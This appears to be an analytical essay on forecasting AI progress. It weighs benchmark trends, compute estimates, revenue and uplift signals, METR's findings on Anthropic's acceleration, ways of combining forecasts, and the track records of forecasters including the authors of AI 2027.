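Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when EU officials drafted the AI Act. At the time, pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, used 90% to 99% of training compute. Companies now get much of the improvement in their models from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

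*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses how much the training stages after pretraining matter. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, looks at pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, with a lower loss being better. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.

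Outsiders also have trouble estimating the compute because companies rarely disclose it. For the same reason, Costa's audit has no figure for any closed system from 2026. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and that Anthropic trained most of this year's models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Willison (2025) recorded a similar, earlier correction from Anthropic, which said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

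The estimates go wrong because each one rests on a chain of guesses. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov had worked partly from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins. After Kaplan's article, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov cut an estimate for the Opus 4 models from the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. The new figure used different assumptions about the number format used in training, how efficiently the chips ran, and how much text the model was trained on relative to its size. Todd took Mythos Preview's price, about five times higher than before, as a hint that the model was five times larger. Mythos prices have since fallen sharply, so price is a rough guide to size.

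Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of computing that training Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that this would put the model roughly on the long-term trend for training compute, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 5x a year. A tenfold error in the guess would equal 17 months of growth at that rate. Kaplan's article doesn't settle the matter, because it refers only to "most" Claude models and Mythos could be an exception.

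Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, though it also gave competitors information they could use. If its training compute figures are right, better algorithms produced more of the progress than outsiders thought. Estimates of Claude's abilities don't change, since those come from tests. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even without much larger training runs. A forecaster who had expected a chip shortage to slow progress sharply should now be less confident of that.

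### Which measures lead and which lag?

The rise of coding agents is the only episode with dates for most of these measures. The agents may have become good enough for wide use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 (You and Bye).

| Measure | Timing | When outsiders find out |
|---|---|---|
| Spending commitments | Lead: Anthropic announced its $50 billion programme about five months before Mythos Preview | At once, if the company announces them |
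| Training compute | Leads, because the company uses it before the model exists | Months later, if ever |
| Rental prices | Lag: H100 contracts rose fastest two to four months after Opus 4.5 | Within about a month |
| Revenue | Lags: Anthropic's annualised revenue tripled in the quarter after Opus 4.5 | 33 days after the end of the third quarter |

These lags may be unusually short, since programmers could start using the agents as soon as they heard about them. An improvement in legal work, for example, might take much longer to show up in revenue. Rental prices were also rising in the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the demand came from models already on sale, so the rise was late evidence about those models rather than a warning of Mythos Preview. The $50 billion programme came early enough to be a warning, but Anthropic would have needed the data centres even if its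 next model had been exactly on trend.

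## How should these signals be combined with benchmark trends?

Revenue comes in dollars, staff surveys in multiples and benchmark scores in points. To combine them, a forecaster has to convert each into an estimate of the same quantity, such as how many months a model is ahead of trend, and judge the likely size of the error in each.

### Weighting by precision

The standard method divides each estimate by the square of its standard error, the typical size of its error, so that precise estimates count for more:

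combined estimate = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

For example, a forecaster might estimate from benchmarks that a model is 2 months ahead of trend, with a standard error of 2 months, and from non-benchmark evidence that it is 8 months ahead, with a standard error of 6 months. The benchmark estimate gets nine times as much weight, and the combined estimate is 2.6 months. If saturation raises the standard error of the benchmark estimate to 6 months, the two estimates get equal weight and the combined estimate rises to 5 months.

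Neither answer takes account of the trend itself. Most new leading models land close to it, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for April 2026 corresponds to a standard error of roughly two months. If the forecaster adds a third estimate of zero months ahead, give or take two, the first answer falls from 2.6 months to 1.4 and the second from 5 to 0.9. When benchmarks saturate, other evidence matters more relative to them, but the forecaster has less evidence overall and so less reason to depart from the trend.

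The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If the two errors in the first example had a correlation of only one third, the noisier estimate should get no weight. The formula also assumes that both estimates measure the same ability, so Epoch's finding that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in cybersecurity can't be treated as a noisy estimate of its general lead.

### Counting observers instead of reports

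Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much correlated sources are worth. If n equally precise sources have errors that all correlate with one another by r, they are worth as much as this number of independent sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent sources. Adding more hardly helps, because at that correlation even a thousand sources count as less than 1.25.

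Yes-or-no signals need the same care, because the likelihood ratio of a second signal depends on how probable it is now that the first has appeared. For example, officials might issue a warning after the restricted release that left the forecaster with a 36% belief in a capability shift. If the officials had tested the model themselves, their warning might have a ratio of 4, which would raise the probability to 69%. If they had only the company's claims to go on, as the Federal Reserve apparently did when it summoned the banks in April, a warning with the same wording might have a ratio of 1.2, which would raise the probability to only 40%.

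To tell independent reports from repeated ones, forecasters can trace each report to whoever used the model, ran the test or saw the data. They can then group the reports by that first observer and update their forecast once per group. A later report in a group justifies a small extra update only if its writer could have noticed an error in the original. If the earliest source they can find is unnamed, it is safer to assume that the source was repeating something already public.

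METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how quickly reports multiply. Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, covered it the next day. Within five days, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, had published long commentaries. All four trace back to METR, whose main public measurement in turn uses Anthropic's capability index. A forecaster who had already counted Anthropic's published scores should therefore update on what METR saw beyond them, such as interviews, internal records and the scores of unreleased models.

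### How far ahead was Mythos Preview in general ability?

Epoch's data contain no score for Mythos Preview, so the argument about its general ability rests mostly on Anthropic's index. Anthropic calculates this index by Epoch's method but includes non-public benchmarks. In April, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead.

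Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and found nothing unusual. Todd puts Mythos Preview's converted score at about 161, but was told this is probably a little high because Anthropic had tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's trend line was at about 159.5 when Anthropic announced the model. That would put Mythos Preview five or six weeks ahead of the trend, well within the normal scatter.

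A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that both measurements use the same Anthropic scores. Anthropic's line compares Claude with earlier Claude models, while Epoch's compares it with the best model from any company. Claude had been trailing: in Epoch AI's data, Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the line for leading models in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below it in February. A Claude model that moved from two months behind the field to one month ahead would therefore be a big improvement on earlier Claude models but only a small advance on the best model available.

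In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues for comparing Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. It probably shares whatever weaknesses lowered their scores on Epoch's index, so if it no longer trails the industry trend, something has improved. This is a good argument for using the Claude trend to forecast Anthropic's future models. The industry trend is the right one for forecasting the best AI available anywhere, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the index 16 days after the Mythos announcement. Forecasters should not average "five months ahead" and "one month ahead" to get three, because the two figures measure progress against different trends.

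The mix of tests may matter too. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) also argues that no capability scale has units of equal size. The figure of "six months of progress in two" therefore depends partly on the index used to measure it.

Several people tried to settle the matter by predicting the model's time horizon. Todd expected about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and 6 hours at 80%. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the statistical blogger abstatisticalconsulting had used Anthropic's index to predict similar horizons of 40.3 and 5.5 hours. In May, METR published a result for an early version of the model. Its 50% horizon was beyond the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably, but its 80% horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes.

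Anthropic's index score is for the version it launched in April, while METR tested a version from February or March. This mismatch weakens some readers' conclusion that the jump was smaller than advertised. The April version was much better at cyber tasks, and the blogger abstatisticalconsulting thinks a similar gap in software engineering is plausible. When Anthropic later recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, the blogger's predictions fell to 33.8 and 4.6 hours, although the model was the same.

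| Statement about Mythos Preview | First observer | New observation? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 points above Anthropic's own trend | Anthropic | Yes |
| About 161 on Epoch's scale | Anthropic | No: the same scores, converted |
| 50% time horizon of about 40 hours (Todd) | Anthropic | No: a prediction from the index |
| 50% time horizon of 33.8 hours (abstatisticalconsulting) | Anthropic | No: a prediction from the revised index |
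| 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes | METR | Yes, but of an earlier version |

### Why one model moves the level more than the rate

The latest score strongly affects the estimated level but has little effect on the estimated rate, which is the slope of a line through all the scores. Suppose Anthropic's eight earlier models had come out three months apart. Adding a ninth that is 5.8 points above the line, or five months ahead of trend, would raise the slope by 11%, from 13.6 to 15.1 points a year.

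The estimated speedup is much larger when the new trend line starts just before Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends on very few models and on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the slope between those two models would have been a third lower.

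A better approach is to estimate the jump and the slope separately, as Epoch AI did for reasoning models. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available at successive dates and checked how well each predicted the next six months of scores. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and earlier models predicted best. They showed a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. But this method needs several models on each side of the break, and in April Mythos was the only model after it.

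What the next models would have to score depends on which story is true. If progress doubled after the jump, Anthropic's models would pull further away from the old line:

| What happened in April | Expected distance above Anthropic's old trend six months later |
|---|---|
| A lucky measurement | 0 points |
| A one-off jump | 5.8 points |
| A jump, then progress at twice the old rate | 12.6 points |

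By November METR had enough data to test whether the rate of improvement had changed. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that if only the public models are counted, a single jump at Mythos could still explain the scores. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation untenable.

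A trend can both jump and become steeper, though. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the scores quite well. The unreleased models also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because two of them share dates with public models. dprkay infers from the shared dates that they are different checkpoints of the same pretrained models.

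METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR suggests that the estimate may fall because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A forecaster should therefore have raised the level in April and barely changed the rate, then in November raised the rate for Anthropic and raised it by less for the industry.

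### Todd's four explanations

In the spring, Todd considered four possible reasons why Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's trend and found chance and a larger training run the most plausible. The explanations matter because they imply different things about the models that came next.

If Mythos Preview was a fluke, or Anthropic had only caught up with its rivals, later models should have returned to the old trend line. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was only 1.0 point above that line. This is some evidence for a fluke, but Opus 4.7 belongs to a smaller class of model, so it would have missed any gain that came from size. The unreleased models in METR's data have since made pure chance unlikely.

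A larger training run could explain much of the jump in capability at Mythos Preview. The model's high price suggested that it was bigger, and Mowshowitz's explanation is that Anthropic had worked out how to train usefully at that size. Such a gain raises the level once, and Anthropic would have to scale up just as sharply again to repeat it. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but that claim is about the whole period since October 2025, not Mythos alone.

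Forecasters may soon be able to test more directly whether a jump in capability came from pretraining or reinforcement learning, because OpenAI published its pretraining loss curve in November and Kaplan published Anthropic's in December. Only a jump from pretraining should appear as an unusually large fall in loss.

If agentic skill is general, a model that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes on tasks lasting weeks might manage tasks lasting months with little further training. Time horizons would then double faster and faster. One of Todd's readers objected that people don't work this way, since a junior developer who can finish a multi-week feature isn't necessarily ready to lead a million-line project. The evidence since then is mixed. Kinniment and colleagues report fast doubling, though on a changed set of tasks. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work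 grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

Todd thought AI-assisted research was the wrong explanation for Mythos Preview, because earlier models had sped up research too little. It is a much more plausible explanation for what happened afterwards. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

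The best challenge to METR's guess comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and nobody attributed the speedup to coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models show no such speedup in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

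Epoch's scores support the pattern. OpenAI's best score rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months before GPT-5 and by 11.7 points in the 11 months after it. OpenAI therefore did not speed up a second time, although its researchers also had coding agents. Anthropic's best score rose at about 13.5 points a year from October 2024 to September 2025, and at about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. These rates depend on which models begin and end each period, and each score could be off by a few points.

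The argument relies on public scores up to the summer, so it misses OpenAI's unreleased models, which later did very well in mathematics, and the internal evidence that METR saw but could not publish. Still, the two explanations imply different futures. A boost from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, whereas research that AI speeds up should keep getting faster as the models improve. Forecasters who can't decide between the explanations should put some probability on each.

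### What happened to the five indicators?

Todd also listed five things to watch over the following three months. The list is worth checking because few forecasters say in advance what would change their minds, though some of the questions took longer than three months to resolve.

| Question in spring 2026 | Evidence by December | Sign of acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| What is Mythos's time horizon at 80% success? | 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version | Probably, but smaller than predicted |
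| Are the next big releases above trend? | Near or below Epoch's trend until August, above Anthropic's own | At Anthropic only |
| Does Anthropic's revenue stay on its faster trend? | 12x over a year, but 4.7x annualised in the third quarter | Until the summer |
| Are there better estimates of uplift? | METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration | Yes |
| Do computing prices keep rising? | Sharp rises in spring, then figures that mix different chips | Unclear |

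The measured time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes fell short of the 6 hours Todd had named, but it was still a faster gain than METR's trend would predict. Todd put Opus 4.6 at about one hour at 80% success, so the increase was 1.6 doublings, or about six months of progress at METR's current pace. Anthropic had the early version within weeks of releasing Opus 4.6. Both horizons are uncertain, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

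On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the trend line in April, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June. No model released between then and mid-August beat Fable 5, and by mid-August the extended trend line was two points higher. Two months without a record is too short a period to establish a slowdown, and the data stop before the strong autumn releases. But they show no sign that Mythos Preview had started a faster trend for the whole industry.

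The news about uplift was more surprising. In July, METR (2026) considered the case where Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code. If coding took half their time before AI, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83x, even if AI helped with nothing else. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of it were padding, the uplift would be 2x.

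In August, as Brinsa describes, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report was less definite, and METR calculated from figures there that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference is negligible for a forecast, but readers couldn't tell from the public wording how close the indicator was to 2.

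If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Forecasters who shared that view should have raised their estimates a good deal, but not all the way to 1.7, because METR itself has doubts about the 80% figure.

The five answers provide less evidence than five independent answers would, because the release and uplift answers both draw on Anthropic's index, and the revenue and computing-price answers both reflect demand for the same coding agents.

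### Mixing forecasts and multiplying evidence

The AI Futures Project combines evidence from time horizons, coding uplift and the leading company's revenue to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. For each type of evidence, the forecasters estimate how capable an AI system would have to be to reach that milestone, then use their model of AI progress to convert that capability into a date.

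Each method needs a guess about where the milestone lies, and some are much harder to make than others. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether a finite one would be enough. If horizons double every 3.6 months, raising the required horizon tenfold delays the date by a year. If revenue grows sixfold a year, which is about what the group expects, raising the required revenue tenfold delays it by 15 months. For uplift, the group's two candidate figures give dates less than four months apart, which is one reason it gives this method the most weight.

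The group then combines the results in a weighted mixture:

P(milestone by date T) = w₁P₁(T) + w₂P₂(T) + w₃P₃(T)

In a mixture, each forecaster chooses their own weights, which add up to one. A mixture is appropriate when a forecaster thinks one of the methods is roughly right but doesn't know which. A forecaster who thinks each method contains separate evidence can multiply likelihood ratios instead.

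How the methods are combined makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose all three methods give a 70% chance that the milestone arrives by a certain date. A weighted average of the three is also 70%, whatever the weights. A forecaster who starts from even odds and treats the methods as independent evidence multiplies the three odds of 7 to 3 together, which gives 343 to 27, or 93%.

The two approaches also treat disagreement differently. In this illustration, each method has a standard deviation of 12 months and the mixture uses equal weights:

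| Months to the milestone, by method | Standard deviation of the mixture | Standard deviation after multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 24 and 24 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 12, 24 and 48 | 19 months | 7 months |

Multiplying the methods' probability distributions gives an equally narrow forecast whether the methods agree or are three years apart, which should worry forecasters who don't fully trust the methods. A mixture of the distributions widens when the methods disagree, but when they agree it is no narrower than a single method's forecast. Forecasters who want agreement to increase their confidence have to narrow the mixture themselves.

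### Should agreement make a forecaster more confident?

Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", even though he had only guessed the inputs and had not worked out the results in his head. He took this as some reason for more confidence and made his final forecast slightly narrower than the mixture.

If the methods had disagreed by years, at least one of them would have been badly wrong, so their agreement is worth something. But they are far from independent:

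- All three use the same model of future computing power and research speed to turn a capability into a date. If that model is too fast, all three dates are too early.
- They share measurements. The revenue method depends on Epoch's index. The uplift method includes a correction for how far Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's version of that index, and its starting point draws partly on a study by METR, which also supplies the time horizons.
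- The same person chose the inputs for each method. Someone who expects the milestone in about two years is likely to find inputs that lead to about two years more reasonable than others, without doing any sums.

The last problem is serious because plausible inputs can produce very different answers. The simple uplift extrapolation alone gives anything from 9 to 36 months. Since each method's answer could have varied so much, close agreement between them may reflect the consistency of one person's expectations. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his.

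Clemen and Winkler's formula helps estimate how much credit is reasonable. If errors in the three methods have a correlation of 0.8, the methods count as 1.15 independent ones, and a standard deviation of 12 months shrinks to about 11. It would shrink to about 9 with a correlation of 0.3, and to about 7 with no correlation. Nobody has measured the correlation, but the shared model makes a high value more plausible. Kokotajlo's small adjustment is therefore about right, though taking his word "independently" literally would justify a much larger one.

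He also compared actual events with *AI 2027*, a scenario his group had published earlier. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, the milestone will arrive in mid-2027, so he moved his forecast a month earlier. Such a small adjustment is sensible because members of his group both wrote the scenario and graded progress against it.

The group could learn more from agreement if different people chose the inputs for each method, wrote them down before anyone ran the model, and did not see one another's choices. Even then, a mistake in the shared model would move all three dates together, so it would not show up as a disagreement. Kokotajlo's co-authors worried about this. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown flaws in the model. Another co-author's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he thought was too confident and cut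 to 60%.

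## How accurate have forecasts using such evidence been?

Adjustments like these depend on personal judgement, and in the earliest contests forecasters badly underestimated AI. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition maths problems. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by mid-2022, and the best model reached 50.3%. But for 2023, Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus both made well-calibrated predictions.

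### Todd's scorecard

In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

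| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Just over 3 hours by spring |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
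| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters on the first two questions and still fell far short.

Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, so more than half were neither computer scientists nor from industry. The experts' forecasting record is therefore weak evidence of how well people who build AI can forecast it.

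The timing of the scorecard also exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated progress. Todd graded many end-of-2026 forecasts in October. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as a model beats it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies may still turn out too high.

Several of the misses also share a cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began with reasoning models would last, and Todd often forecast values halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did this would have forecast too little progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons, so those three misses are closer to a single mistake. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

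Todd's other mistake was to think in percentage points. On Ho and colleagues' logistic curve with a slope of 1, raising a score from 2% to 4% takes 0.71 units of capability, almost as much as the 0.81 needed to go from 10% to 20%. Going from 10% to 12% takes only 0.20. Someone who sees a score on a hard benchmark rise by two points and expects another two next year will usually guess too low.

### Were company leaders nearly right?

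Todd suggests that forecasters would have done well by assuming that whatever leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. Dario Amodei's best-known short-term prediction, made in March 2025, was that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Todd's rule would extend that deadline to September 2026. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models were writing "most of the code" at major AI companies. This is consistent with Todd's rule but doesn't confirm it, because "most" could mean 60%.

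A range that runs from on time to three times as long is also hard to prove wrong, and it is unclear whether to apply it to longer forecasts by adding months or by multiplying. If a leader expects something in two years, adding up to 12 months gives a range of two to three years, while multiplying by up to three gives two to six years.

Leaders' records look much worse on a different set of predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, logs "the loudest public predictions" about AI and counts one success among the five it has resolved. The failures include Amodei's prediction about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The loudest predictions are probably also the most extreme, and the site gives no credit for predictions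 that come true a few months late, whereas Todd's correction gives them credit. Five predictions are too few to be conclusive, but both records support treating a leader's predicted date as the earliest plausible one.

### What did 421 forecasters expect of 2025?

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so this group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress.

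| Measure | Latest figure at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

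On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected models to fail 12% of the tasks, and the best model failed 19%. Some had argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that companies were training specifically for the benchmark, and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is puzzled that the score wasn't higher. Faulty questions probably affect only 5% to 10% of the benchmark, and models have collectively solved 87% of the problems. The miss may just have been bad luck.

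The forecasters expected models to fail 38% of the tasks in Cybench, but the best model failed 18%. Judging from a few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its trend. Many also thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would attract. This is a rare recorded case of forecasters adjusting a benchmark forecast for companies' incentives to disclose. The adjustment made their forecast worse, which is a reason for caution when drawing conclusions from a company's silence.

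These forecasters were close on most benchmarks but underestimated revenue, which was the biggest surprise. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, which explains part of the error. But even if they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and tripled it, the top of the growth range many had in mind, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

The forecasters overestimated some outcomes and underestimated others. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to "high", and it did. Nobody could score a similar question about persuasion because OpenAI dropped that category. Forecasts about a company's decisions can fail to resolve in this way even when the technology is easy to test.

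### How close was *AI 2027*?

In *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about three years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the AI Futures Project's later range is 70% to 90%. At that pace, events would be two to five months behind the scenario by September 2026, 17 months after its publication.

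The grade depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking the median of those gave 84%. The individual results varied widely:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%.
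- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that Lifland and Kokotajlo now consider representative of their old model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

A strict grader would use the published curve, since that is what readers saw. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own work, though their predictions were specific and public, and anyone can redo the calculations.

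This is still a better record than most experts have. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the scenario's most dramatic claims are about 2027, when automated research is supposed to make progress explode. A good record on the gradual progress before then is only weak evidence that this will happen.

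### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Anthropic's staff work with unreleased models, so the prediction is a useful test of how well insiders forecast.

Anthropic's forecast is less precise than it sounds. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its public summary, but in its formal submission it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as" then. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (late 2025), Ryan Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50% and gave his own estimate as 6%.

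Greenblatt took powerful AI to mean systems that could do virtually all AI research without human help and most office work that people can do remotely. He gave several reasons for doubt. METR's trend at the time pointed to a time horizon of only about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and real engineering is messier than METR's tasks. The last few skills needed to automate a job might take a long time to arrive. Even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. An advance large enough to break the trend seemed to come about once a decade.

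He also worked backwards from March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. The right-hand column compares his steps with later evidence.

| Date | What the prediction would require | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers 1.8 times as fast | Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview in April: 1.75 times |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast | METR's July calculation: 2.83 times, if the extra code was as good as the old |
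| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months | Public models reached up to 27 hours in November |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | No public sign of this |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

Events may have stayed surprisingly close to this timetable until the summer. Greenblatt had not expected a speed-up of 1.75 times until the end of 2026, but he estimates that it came in April. He had also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached that level by July 2026.

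The later steps look out of reach. If companies' internal models are three months ahead of public ones, they would have time horizons of about 50 hours, still far short of many months of work. At Google DeepMind, most code changes still needed a person's help in October. AI has arguably met Anthropic's standard in mathematics, but the prediction was about most disciplines.

As of December 2026, the prediction is still open but will probably fail. Greenblatt would call it clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of the work he listed. Amodei seems to have pushed back his own date. In June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for "a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. Over 15 months, the middle of his range has moved about 11 months later.

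A failure would be weaker evidence against Anthropic's judgement than critics may claim, because half of well-judged 50% forecasts fail. It would favour Greenblatt's 6% over an assumed 50% for Anthropic by 94 to 50, or less than two to one, while a success would favour Anthropic by more than eight to one.

### Should forecasters defer to superforecasters?

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that superforecasters' opinions about AI should hardly change anyone's mind. Larsen would defer to people who have a good record in the specific field, who work in a field that strongly selects for being right, or whose arguments keep proving sound. Larsen thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated benchmark progress, and the ones Larsen has talked to were intelligent but knew little about the subject.

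Larsen also worries that people who copy one another's conclusions stop contributing their own information. A forecast adopted from a colleague is a derived report, and a survey can count the same forecast many times.

Defenders of general forecasting skill reply that AI's future depends on regulation and adoption as well as technology, and nobody has a proven record of forecasting all three. Specialists can also share blind spots, particularly if they belong to the same small community. The defenders accept that superforecasters did badly at predicting benchmark results, but question how much that should count.

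The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* allows a rough answer. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament, which included four questions on AI tests:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
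| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

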